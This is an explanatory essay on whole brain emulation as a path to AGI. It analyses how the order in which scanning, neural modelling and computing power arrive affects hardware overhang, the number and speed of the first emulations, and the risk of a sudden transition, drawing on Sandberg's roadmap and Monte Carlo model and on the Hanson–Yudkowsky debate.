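# Whole brain emulation as a route to AGI: how the order of research milestones changes the risk

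## What whole brain emulation is and what has to be achieved first

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed way of reproducing a brain in software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves as the original would. An emulation is one running copy of such a model, and its template is the person whose brain was scanned. Since the model is software, its owners could run several emulations from a single scan.

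Whole brain emulation depends on three milestones: scanning, neural modelling and computing power. Scanning means recording a brain's structure, and whatever chemistry matters, in enough detail to build a model. Neural modelling means understanding each type of cell and synapse well enough to turn the scan into a working simulation. There must also be enough computing power to run the simulation, at a price somebody will pay. These milestones can be reached at different times, and whichever comes last helps determine how fast the first emulations run and how many there are. If scanning or neural modelling comes last, the first emulation may arrive when more computing power is available than it needs, a situation known as a hardware overhang.

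Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the technical roadmap from which later work still starts, after a workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. They separate emulation from simulation with a short piece of mathematics. A brain has a state x(t), receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t), following the rules

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

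A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that it reaches those outputs through corresponding internal states. This standard is too demanding if applied strictly, because even the smallest difference in starting state makes chaotic systems diverge, and three neurons are enough to form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

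*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Success also comes in degrees. In Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first emulations to be generic, with no single brain as their template, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough.

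### From a preserved brain to a running emulation

The process starts with preserving the brain. Current high-resolution scanning methods destroy it, so the subject either has already died or is killed as part of the process. Technicians chemically fix the tissue to keep its structure intact, then cut it into pieces that a microscope can image. They must be able to match every severed branch of every cell across each cut, so they can accept far less damage than in ordinary laboratory work.

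Scanning comes next. The thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres across or less, and participants at the 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can reach this resolution, but they show shape much better than chemistry, and a synapse's strength depends partly on which receptor proteins it holds. Expansion microscopy partly solves this problem by swelling the tissue inside a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and by using fluorescent labels to mark particular proteins.

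Reconstruction turns the images into a wiring diagram. Software lines up neighbouring images and traces each neuron through them. It can break one neuron into fragments or join two neurons into one, and human proofreaders correct these mistakes. Most of the raw data can then be discarded. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres yields about 10²¹ bytes, while a list of its 170 trillion synapses, at roughly 100 bits each, takes up about 2 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁵ bytes).

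To simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, each neuron needs an equation that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and each equation needs values for its parameters. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, in which a neuron's voltage rises with its input, leaks away over time, and triggers a pulse and a reset when it crosses a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model requires 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through channels in the cell membrane, requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Some of the parameter values may come straight from the images, because the size of a synapse predicts its strength in mouse cortex. Others have to come from recordings of living cells, and how much function can be inferred from structure alone remains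 an open problem. The model also needs rules for learning, because synapses change with use.

Once the model has its equations and numbers, it can run. Computers update every cell and synapse many times per simulated second and pass the signals between them. The emulation also needs a body through which to sense and act, either a robot body or a simulated one in a virtual world. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a full simulated body would take about a hundred trillion operations per second, and surroundings convincing to every sense several hundred trillion. Simulating the brain itself would take far more. Opinions differ on how closely the new body must match the old one. Motor skills are fitted to a person's own limbs, and hormones affect mood, but people lose limbs and organs without losing their memories or identity.

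Sandberg and Bostrom propose that researchers emulate worms first, then insects, mice and larger mammals, before trying a human. Experimenters can test an animal emulation directly by training the animal before scanning it and then checking whether the emulation has the trained response.

### Levels of detail

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules that process information in the manner of classic AI (level 1) down to quantum interactions (level 11). The table shows how steeply the demands rise across four of these levels. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second, and the table gives the number an emulation needs to run as fast as a living brain. The last column gives the year in which a million dollars would buy that much processing, according to the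 more optimistic of Sandberg and Bostrom's two 2008 trends.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ small compartments of cells | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 100 chemical concentrations in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
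| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Between levels 4 and 5, memory grows by a quarter but processing grows ten-thousandfold, because the model has to solve more computationally demanding equations at shorter time steps. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures "quite debatable". Multiplying the inputs for level 4 gives 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. On the more cautious trend, for commodity computers, the first three dates move to 2042, 2068 and 2087.

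Any emulation above the atomic level depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that small events affect larger ones only in aggregate. Lasers have this separation, so physicists can predict how the light grows and fades without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If the brain has it at some level, a model at that level can leave out everything finer, but if there is no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, where the model tracks the states and positions of protein complexes.

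Nobody has settled the matter since. Zanichelli and colleagues still quote the roadmap's range for a human brain, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, as a fair picture of the uncertainty. Their "minimal brain emulation" requires accurate wiring, neurons divided into compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, and connections that grow and disappear, which puts it at level 5 or finer. The more detailed of their two worked cases has five compartments per neuron and needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, roughly 1/700 of the 2008 figure for level 5. The estimate is lower because it leaves things out, including long-term learning.

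The choice of level therefore moves the computing milestone by decades and moves the other milestones too. Fine-grained models need enormous amounts of simple data and rest on well-understood physics. Within limits, understanding can substitute for computing power. Coarse models need far less data and computing, but their builders have to know what each piece of brain does before they can replace it with a simpler one.

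### Copying without explaining

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that emulation needs knowledge of the brain's parts (neural modelling) but very little knowledge of why circuits made of those parts produce thought and learning (system-level understanding). They give the example of rhythmic firing across many neurons, which may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If so, a correct model of the cells would produce both the rhythm and the binding, even if its builders knew about neither.

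The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, made the same point in an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*. To run an old program on a new computer, someone can study what the program does, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, without learning how the program works. Hanson argued that to emulate a brain, it is enough to know how each type of cell processes signals.

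The comparison with emulating an old computer holds for the program but understates the difficulty of emulating the machine. An old computer comes with a specification of what its processor does with each instruction, whereas researchers have to find out by experiment which properties of neurons matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides this work by timescale. The biophysics of how a neuron responds over milliseconds is well established. The rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, form and vanish over hours and weeks are much less certain, and they depend on gene expression, hormones and sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might talk sensibly at first but gradually become less like the person it was copied from, much as long-term use of a drug can change a person.

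Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since researchers need it to judge which data matter and to test the result. What Hanson introduces with "only" therefore includes a lot of difficult biology. But none of that biology is a theory of intelligence, so the argument that researchers could copy a brain without explaining its intelligence still holds.

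### Emulation and other kinds of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A faithful emulation of a healthy adult would qualify, and it would have the memories and skills of the person it was copied from. Hanson adds that emulations would inherit human desires, including those that no longer serve any purpose.

In brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, engineers take a principle from the brain, such as a learning rule or a pattern of wiring, and build a new system around it. They do not copy any individual, and the new system will not necessarily have human motives. Engineers can also build AI without reference to the brain. Schons says today's large language models are not brain emulations, comparing them to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers and muscles. The distinction between these two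 kinds of AI is blurred, because artificial neural networks go back to simplified models of neurons from the 1940s.

Emulation and brain-inspired AI draw on much of the same research. Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuromorphic engineering from partial results as one benefit of working towards emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats the same fact as an objection, because emulation research first produces a partial understanding of the brain, which others can use before any emulation exists.

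### The question of order

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published their paper in 2014, but some citations give 2013, the year it was accepted. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. Emulation looks safer if it comes sooner, while computers are slower, and perhaps also if people scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them. It also looks safer, and open research more advisable, if computer security is good enough for owners to keep their computing power from thieves.

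"Before neuroscience fully understands them" can mean two things. It may mean before neural modelling works. Laboratories could then scan brains but not run them, and scans would accumulate until the models worked. Or it may mean before anyone has system-level understanding. Emulations would then already be running, and their owners could copy or pause them, but nobody could explain why they think as they do or redesign them to think better. Eckersley and Sandberg say they prefer early scanning because it would increase the initial population of emulations. That fits the first meaning better, since laboratories could use the first working model to run many stored scans.

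## How the last milestone sets the speed and number of the first emulations

Once an emulation works, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow. If C is the computing power they have, and c is the power one emulation needs to think as fast as a living person, their capacity is

K = C / c.

They can spend this capacity on copies, on running speed or on a mixture:

number of copies × running speed = K.

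With K = 1,000 they could run 1,000 emulations at normal speed, ten at a hundred times normal speed, or 10,000 at a tenth of it. When K is below 1, even a single emulation runs slower than a person. In 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation of a billion neurons, which they described as larger than a cat's brain. According to details quoted in Hanson's blog post *Bad Emulation Advance*, the supercomputer took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity, so K for that network was 0.01. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that two leading scientists argued publicly over the simulation's worth, but the value of K doesn't depend on which of them was right.

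The trade-off between copies and speed is only approximate, because each copy needs its own memory. An emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but no more memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out. On the 2008 roadmap's figures for a spiking neural network, 1,000 copies would need 8 million terabytes of memory, while one emulation running 1,000 times faster would need only 8,000 terabytes.

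Speed also has a limit, which Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, attributes to how far computers can divide a brain's work among processors. A simulation advances in small steps and must finish each one before starting the next. Suppose each step covers a millisecond of brain time and takes at least a microsecond to compute, however many processors share the work. The emulation can then run at most 1,000 times faster than a person, and any spare capacity can only run more copies. Early emulations might not reach this limit. Hanson pointed out in *Extropy* (1994) that their first co-workers would mostly be ordinary people using equipment designed for human speeds, so a much faster mind might not repay the cost of its hardware.

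### The size of the overhang

K on the day of arrival depends on how long the computers have been waiting. Suppose that a given budget can buy enough computing power for one emulation D years before scanning and neural modelling are both ready, and that computing power per dollar doubles every d years. There are D/d doublings during the wait, so on arrival the same budget buys

K = 2^(D/d)

emulations. With D = 20 and d = 2, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or about 1,000 minds for the price of one.

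This is the size of the hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes the opposite situation for AI in general, in which the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, so the first systems are expensive and rare.

K depends exponentially on the wait, so modest changes in the wait or in the pace of hardware progress change K a lot. The table gives rounded values of K for several combinations of the two.

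| Years of waiting (D) | Doubling every 1.5 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 1,000 |

Uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs matters just as much. In the 2008 roadmap, an electrophysiological model (level 5) needs 10,000 times the processing of a spiking neural network (level 4). On the roadmap's cautious trend, a million dollars buys enough processing for level 5 in 2068. If neural modelling succeeded that year, the same money would buy one emulation if level 5 proved necessary, or 10,000 if level 4 was enough.

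The formula also assumes a fixed budget, and a larger budget would buy proportionally more emulations. If one emulation originally cost a million dollars, a billion dollars would pay for about a million emulations after a 20-year wait. This assumes the buyer can buy or rent that many machines without driving up the price.

### What happens when each milestone comes last

If computing power comes last, laboratories can scan brains and model cells but cannot yet afford to run a human brain. The public then has plenty of warning because, as Sandberg notes, emulations of smaller animals would already work, and only the size of the human brain would prevent a human emulation. There is no overhang, and the first human emulation uses up most or all of its project's budget. In Sandberg's simulation of when the first emulations arrive and how many there are, that budget lies between a million and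 a billion dollars. He assumes that an emulation starts to compete with human workers when its price falls to roughly a million dollars. If the first one cost a billion, the price would have to fall a thousandfold before emulations could compete, which takes ten doublings, or 20 years if d = 2. Hanson therefore expects emulations to take over jobs slowly as their costs fall. He also worries less about unequal access in this case, because computing is a large industry with many competing producers.

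If scanning comes last, working neural models and spare computing power are already in place. Emulated mice might come before emulated people, since a small brain takes less scanning, and they would show the public what it means to copy a mind and speed it up. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson expects scanning to improve fairly steadily. But the scanning industry is small, so one unexpectedly large investment could bring the first human emulation sooner. Its owners would then have a single mind to copy and enough computing power to run multiple copies.

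Hanson foresees billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned, filling most of the available jobs before anyone scans a hundredth person. A 20-year overhang would not produce that many immediately. At 1,000 minds per million dollars, a billion minds cost a trillion dollars, so a population that size needs either a longer overhang or years of building computers after the first emulation. Hardware would limit the number of emulations, and they would be copies of only a few different people if scanning were slow.

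If neural modelling comes last, there may be very little warning. Hanson thinks progress in modelling cells is harder to predict than progress in chips or microscopes, and that a burst of insight could set off a sudden transition. He expects such a transition to cause large inequalities in economic and military power, both among the competing teams and the people whose jobs emulations take. According to Sandberg, the breakthrough might come after the public has seen no progress for a long time and stopped paying attention.

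A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that emulation could advance suddenly, though most technologies improve gradually, because its builders copy a finished design instead of working one out. The commenter compared this to picking a lock with advanced technology behind it, where better picks bring no visible gain until the lock opens. Animal emulations would also give less warning in this case, because a human emulation could follow soon after an emulated mouse if the same advance in modelling worked for both and the scanners and computers for both were ready.

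However, neural modelling may not arrive all at once. If the learning rules were solved last, an early emulation might deteriorate after an hour's conversation. That would be an obvious warning, and correcting the rules might take years. This case would therefore be less sudden if half-correct models produced something people would notice.

Hanson's Extropy article calls the day uploading becomes profitable a "dawn", after which the number of emulations grows as fast as factories can build brains and bodies and somebody can pay for them. A copy of a trained lawyer is already trained, so it needs no childhood or schooling. Hanson still expected some delay, because emulations would have to learn jobs their template wasn't trained for, and labour markets take time to absorb new workers.

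Hanson therefore wants computing power to come last. When DARPA, the American military research agency, was spending at least $40 million on a processor that mimics the brain, he called this "exactly the wrong research", because faster hardware makes it less likely that hardware will be the last milestone. In an online discussion, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a reader cited his argument as a reason to pledge $250 to OpenWorm, a project to model a complete worm cell by cell. One commenter agreed that the faster cell simulation advances, the weaker the computers it will run on. Another replied that if simulating cells became a major use of computers, designers might build hardware specially for it. That would raise K again, even if the general trend did not change.

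### Why earlier emulation might be more gradual

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Sandberg made a similar argument about AI as a whole. Their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) addresses the claim that cheap hardware will soon bring human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

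If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and later progress can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep improving past the level needed, so whoever finds the missing insight can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and gradual transition, and pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

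Sandberg argues that a sharp transition is dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the systems safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to cut corners.

Their evidence that software was the bottleneck is now out of date. They observed that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, with twenty times as many people in computer science, had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. In the following decade, large neural networks showed how much AI could gain from more computing power. But the argument is conditional, so its conclusion about each case still follows.

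Sandberg added that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too", because researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience. But a late transition could still be smooth if emulation needs more detail than anyone expects, because computing power could still be scarce when it arrives. For example, on the roadmap's cautious trend, a million dollars would not buy enough computing power for a model of the brain's chemistry (level 6) until 2087. The date of arrival is therefore a poor guide to K unless one also knows how much computing power an emulation needs.

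If that need is held fixed, the date does matter. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore prefer emulation to come sooner, when slower processors would make its impact more gradual. In the formula, with a long overhang and d = 2, bringing the date forward by ten years divides K by 32.

But the effect of an earlier date depends on which technology speeds up. If neural modelling is last, speeding it up shortens the wait and shrinks the overhang, while faster computers enlarge the overhang without changing the date. If computing power is last, faster progress in chips brings emulation sooner, but K still starts near 1 and then grows more quickly. So "sooner is safer" is not an argument for accelerating chips, but it is one for accelerating scanning and neural modelling, which Sandberg had already suggested in 2010.

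### A race between states

The claim also assumes that a few slow emulations will have only a mild effect on the world. The economist James Miller disputed this in "Billion Dollar Bots", a post from a 2008 online debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a group that has $300 million to spend and rents roughly $3 billion of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours. Its emulation thinks at a tenth of human speed and is commercially useless, but the group accepts the loss for the prestige of being first.

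Everyone would then know that emulation works and could expect Moore's law to make it cheap. Miller thought governments would respond by spending trillions on crash programmes. The American and Chinese militaries would face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer to go slowly and safely but each would do better by rushing whatever the other did. Hanson replied that Miller was assuming people would behave as if already in a total war, and that there "need not be" a race to win. Miller answered by pointing to John von Neumann, the mathematician who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

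By Miller's figures, money alone would probably not make such a race sudden. If $3 billion of hardware runs one emulation at a tenth of normal speed, running one at full speed takes $30 billion, and a trillion dollars would buy enough for only about 33. Reaching a million would need another 15 doublings of computing power per dollar, or 30 years at d = 2. This slow start would give governments time to negotiate treaties and inspections, but also decades in which to fear each other's programmes. It would not protect against the danger in Miller's scenario, which comes from what people expect emulations to become and starts long before there are many of them.

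### Cheaper emulations after arrival

That timetable assumes that the computing power one emulation needs, c, stays fixed. Hanson expected it to fall quickly. In the same debate, he predicted that the first successful project would include as much detail as it could, just to get an emulation that worked. Its engineers would then try many ways to simplify the emulation while checking that it stayed sane. He expected them to find "several orders of magnitude" of savings easily, after which further savings would be much harder to find.

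Dividing c by 1,000 multiplies K by 1,000, about as much as 20 years of waiting would at d = 2. If engineers made this reduction within two years of the first emulation, an overhang would appear after arrival even though computing power was the last milestone. In Miller's example, the trillion dollars of hardware that could run 33 emulations could then run about 33,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's opponent in the debate, doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the mind worked. He wrote that claiming to make a bird emulation thousands of times more efficient without knowing how birds work is a much stronger claim than claiming to emulate the whole bird. He added that a technology that could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could also upgrade them. If he is right, savings on this scale would make emulations smarter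 as well as more numerous.

Hanson replied that he was comparing later emulations with a first one that probably contained far more detail than it needed. His argument is the stronger one here, but only within limits. The roadmap's step from level 5 to level 4 cuts the required computation by a factor of 10,000. Engineers could make that step by replacing detailed neurons with simpler ones and checking that the emulation's behaviour stayed within the brain's own noise. This requires neural modelling but no theory of intelligence. It works only if the brain can do without the extra detail. Once engineers had removed all the unnecessary detail, further reductions would require reorganising the circuits, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply in full.

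It also matters when engineers find these savings. If computing power is the last milestone, they will have spent years fitting emulations of animal brains onto machines that are too small, and will have had good reason to leave out whatever they could. Savings found in those years bring the first human emulation forward instead of making later ones cheaper. Engineers might still miss some, because nobody can tell from a mouse emulation whether a shortcut would damage a person's speech or sanity. Hanson's prediction fits better if computing power is plentiful when the first emulation works, because its builders would have had little reason to look for savings.

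Shulman, who also contributed to the debate, considered what would happen if emulated engineers took over the work of making emulations cheaper. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware the project has, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research accumulates. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s).

If e grows in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. If e grows more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it grows faster, each takes less time. Shulman argued that a project with ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would see an immediate explosion of improvement. His equation supports a weaker claim. With ten times the hardware, the same events happen in a tenth of the time, but doublings that were slowing down still slow down. Whether they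 slow down depends on e, which nobody can measure before emulations exist. Even the tenfold acceleration assumes that researchers can divide their work freely, which Sandberg doubted in *Why early singularities are softer*. He thought that 10,000 people researching for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Running emulations faster would help where adding copies would not, except when they had to wait for a physical experiment.

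Shulman's scenario starts when running an emulated engineer costs less than employing a human one. Until then, a project gains little by replacing its staff. After that, computing power limits its research instead of the supply of experts, and he estimates that a government could add many millions of researchers by handing over a large share of its country's server farms. If emulations arrive early, when limited hardware makes them expensive to run, change would therefore be gradual at first, but it could speed up sharply once they cost less than an engineer's wages.

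*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 study from Forethought, examines the same feedback in AI systems that improve AI software without new hardware. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that they would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. Emulated engineers working on emulations would probably find less to improve at first. AI developers can redesign software because people wrote it, but an emulation runs on circuits that nobody designed and that its builders may not understand.

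## Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates and first numbers

Nobody knows when researchers will reach any of the three milestones, or which will come last. In 2014 Sandberg used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn his guesses about them into probabilities. Such a simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows what the guesses imply together.

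### One run, step by step

Each run goes through the same six steps.

1. Draw a level of detail from the 2008 roadmap's scale. The draws centre near electrophysiology (level 5), in line with the view of most workshop participants, and vary by about one level. The level determines how much processing an emulation needs.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1–10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
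3. Draw a future for computing. The program takes a random sample from a historical record of computing power per dollar, which the researchers Koh and Magee published in 2006, and fits an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. The computing date is the year in which the budget first buys enough power to run one emulation at normal speed.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
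5. Add a scanning time, with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. The mean comes from comparable engineering efforts such as the Human Genome Project. If the draw is negative, the program drops the minus sign.
6. Add a separate time for neural modelling to the same starting year, this time with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when all three milestones are in place:

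arrival = max(computing date, scanning date, modelling date).

Suppose that in an invented run the program draws level 5, which needs 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $100 million. The project can run an emulation once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ operations per second. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a dollar bought roughly 600 million instructions per second in 2014, so computing has to become about 160,000 times cheaper. In this run, the curve reaches that price in 2045. Research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and neural modelling takes 35, so they finish in 2042 and 2065. The emulation therefore arrives in 2065, when neural modelling is finished, 20 years after the computing became affordable.

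### Results of the 100,000 runs

Sandberg ran the program 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Emulation arrived before 2053 in a quarter of these runs, after 2080 in another quarter, and before 2040 in 2.4 per cent. Computing power was the last milestone in 56 per cent, neural modelling in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

In 20 per cent of all runs, the curve levelled off before any project could afford an emulation. Sandberg warns against treating this as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation never happens. But the dates exclude these runs, and including them lowers the chance of an emulation before 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent.

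Scanning rarely comes last, largely because of how Sandberg set up the model. Scanning and neural modelling start in the same year, but modelling has a much wider spread of possible durations, so it usually takes longer. Sandberg gives modelling a wider spread because he sees scanning as an engineering project and turning a scan into a working model as an open-ended scientific problem. Past projects don't help forecast how long that problem will take, because nobody can tell which ones it resembles until the work is well advanced.

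### Overshoot

Sandberg measures the hardware overhang by "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computers can run on the day emulation arrives. This is the capacity K from the previous section, with the budget fixed at that amount.

When computing power comes last, the project can afford exactly one emulation. If it spent $1 million, the overshoot is 1. If it spent $1 billion, a million dollars buys a thousandth of an emulation, so the overshoot is 0.001. The model's assumptions place every run in which computing power comes last between these two values.

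In the invented run, a million dollars would buy a hundredth of the computing needed for an emulation in 2045. If computing became another thousand times cheaper by 2065, the overshoot would be 10. If level 4 had been enough, the overshoot would have been 100,000, but the emulation would still have arrived in 2065 because neural modelling was still the last part to be finished. If neural modelling had taken only ten years, the emulation would have arrived in 2045 with an overshoot of 0.01.

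Sandberg also reports far larger overshoots, with a quarter of runs at several billion or more and a tenth reaching 10¹⁶. These percentiles appear in a passage about runs in which scanning or neural modelling came last, so they probably describe only those runs. If so, about 11 per cent of all successful runs have an overshoot of several billion or more, and about 4 per cent reach 10¹⁶. He also notes that the densest half of all the results lies below 1,000. This offers limited reassurance, because runs in which computing power came last make up more than half of the total.

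An overshoot of 10¹⁶ means that one dollar buys enough computing power for ten billion minds, more than the number of people alive. Such results occur only if the brain turns out to be simple to simulate and the breakthrough comes after computing has improved enormously. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them, and the hardware curves are a good reason for doubt. By 2100, the top 5 per cent of curves offer at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second for a dollar. Sandberg's footnotes give a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom. A dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer to stay within that limit, so the most extreme overshoots reflect the curve-fitting more than the prospects for emulation.

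Electricity could also keep the actual number of emulations below the simulated number. Sandberg extended the historical trend in computers' energy efficiency and found that, in most runs, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain. In some runs, it uses more than the world's electricity production at the time he wrote. After 2050, many of his efficiency curves approach or pass the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit. Computers could get below that limit only with reversible operations, which erase nothing. The simulation ignores the cost of energy, so its overshoot counts every emulation a buyer has the machines for, even if the buyer can't pay to run them all.

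The date of arrival alone is a poor guide to how many emulations there will be. In the simulation, emulation tends to arrive later in runs where computing power comes last, partly because the model assumes that research starts within 30 years, and partly because some hardware curves only just reach the required level before they flatten. Many late arrivals therefore have little or no overshoot, while some early ones have a lot.

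### Different hardware data

Earlier versions of the paper used a record of computing costs that the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001. Sandberg kept the earlier results in one appendix and, in another, replaced the S-shaped curve with an exponential, which never levels off. The table compares the three versions. The dates and the shares for the last milestone cover only successful runs.

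| | Koh and Magee data, S-curve | Nordhaus data, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no emulation | 20% | 51% | None, since the curve reaches any level eventually |
| First quartile | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Median | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Third quartile | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Computing power last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neural modelling last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |

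With the older data, neural modelling replaces computing power as the most common last milestone. The two records are not independent, since AI Impacts traces much of both to the same earlier collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The S-curves fitted to them are fairly similar for past years but diverge for future ones. The median computing power per dollar in 2100 is about a trillion times higher with the Koh and Magee data.

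The reversal depends partly on which runs Sandberg counts. With the Nordhaus data, computing power is never sufficient in 51 per cent of runs and comes last in 32 per cent of the rest, so it is the obstacle in about 67 per cent of all runs. The equivalent figure for the Koh and Magee data is about 65 per cent, so the choice of data hardly changes how often computing power is the main difficulty. But with the older Nordhaus data, many late arrivals become runs with no arrival at all, and neural modelling comes last in a larger share of the successful runs. Anyone preparing for a world with emulations needs to know this share, which does change with the data.

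The exponential curve puts emulation half a century later than the S-curve does, even though it has no ceiling, because a single exponential has to average the rapid progress of recent decades with the much slower growth of earlier years. An S-curve can follow the recent progress before it flattens. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the same Koh and Magee records and found that a plain exponential fits them badly, because doubling times have shrunk. Several faster-growing curves fitted well, and the data were not enough to identify the best one, even though their predictions soon diverge widely. Some of those curves reach infinity in a finite time, so they must also fail at some point. The 2115 median therefore relies on a curve that fits the historical record badly, but the record does not show which curve should replace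 it.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to the ceiling in the version with the Nordhaus data. He found it "crazy implausible" that the cost of computing would soon stop falling for ever while computers remained much more expensive than brains. He also objected that project budgets never grow, as if economic growth had stopped. A commenter there defended part of the result, arguing that simulating a protein is vastly harder than using one, so a brain might always be cheaper than a detailed simulation of a brain. This defence is strongest for fine-grained models and has little force if spiking neurons are enough, because then the computer can leave the proteins out.

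Growing budgets would make little difference while computing is still getting cheaper quickly. A budget that grows 3 per cent a year increases about 4.4-fold in 50 years, which adds only as much computing power as about two doublings of computing power per dollar. Once computing stops getting much cheaper, growing budgets would be the main source of further computing power, and would turn some of the failed runs into very late successes. The $1 billion ceiling on budgets also looks low now. Epoch AI's figures put spending on AI chips at about $60 billion in the last three months of 2025, though the chips were not bought for brain emulation.

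The same research group found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that would give a tenfold gain in roughly six years. AI Impacts, using a different measure, reported a tenfold gain every four years or so from 2000 to 2014, and a much slower pace for the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017. Progress has therefore been uneven since Sandberg wrote but has not stopped, which is still compatible with an S-curve that flattens in the second half of the century.

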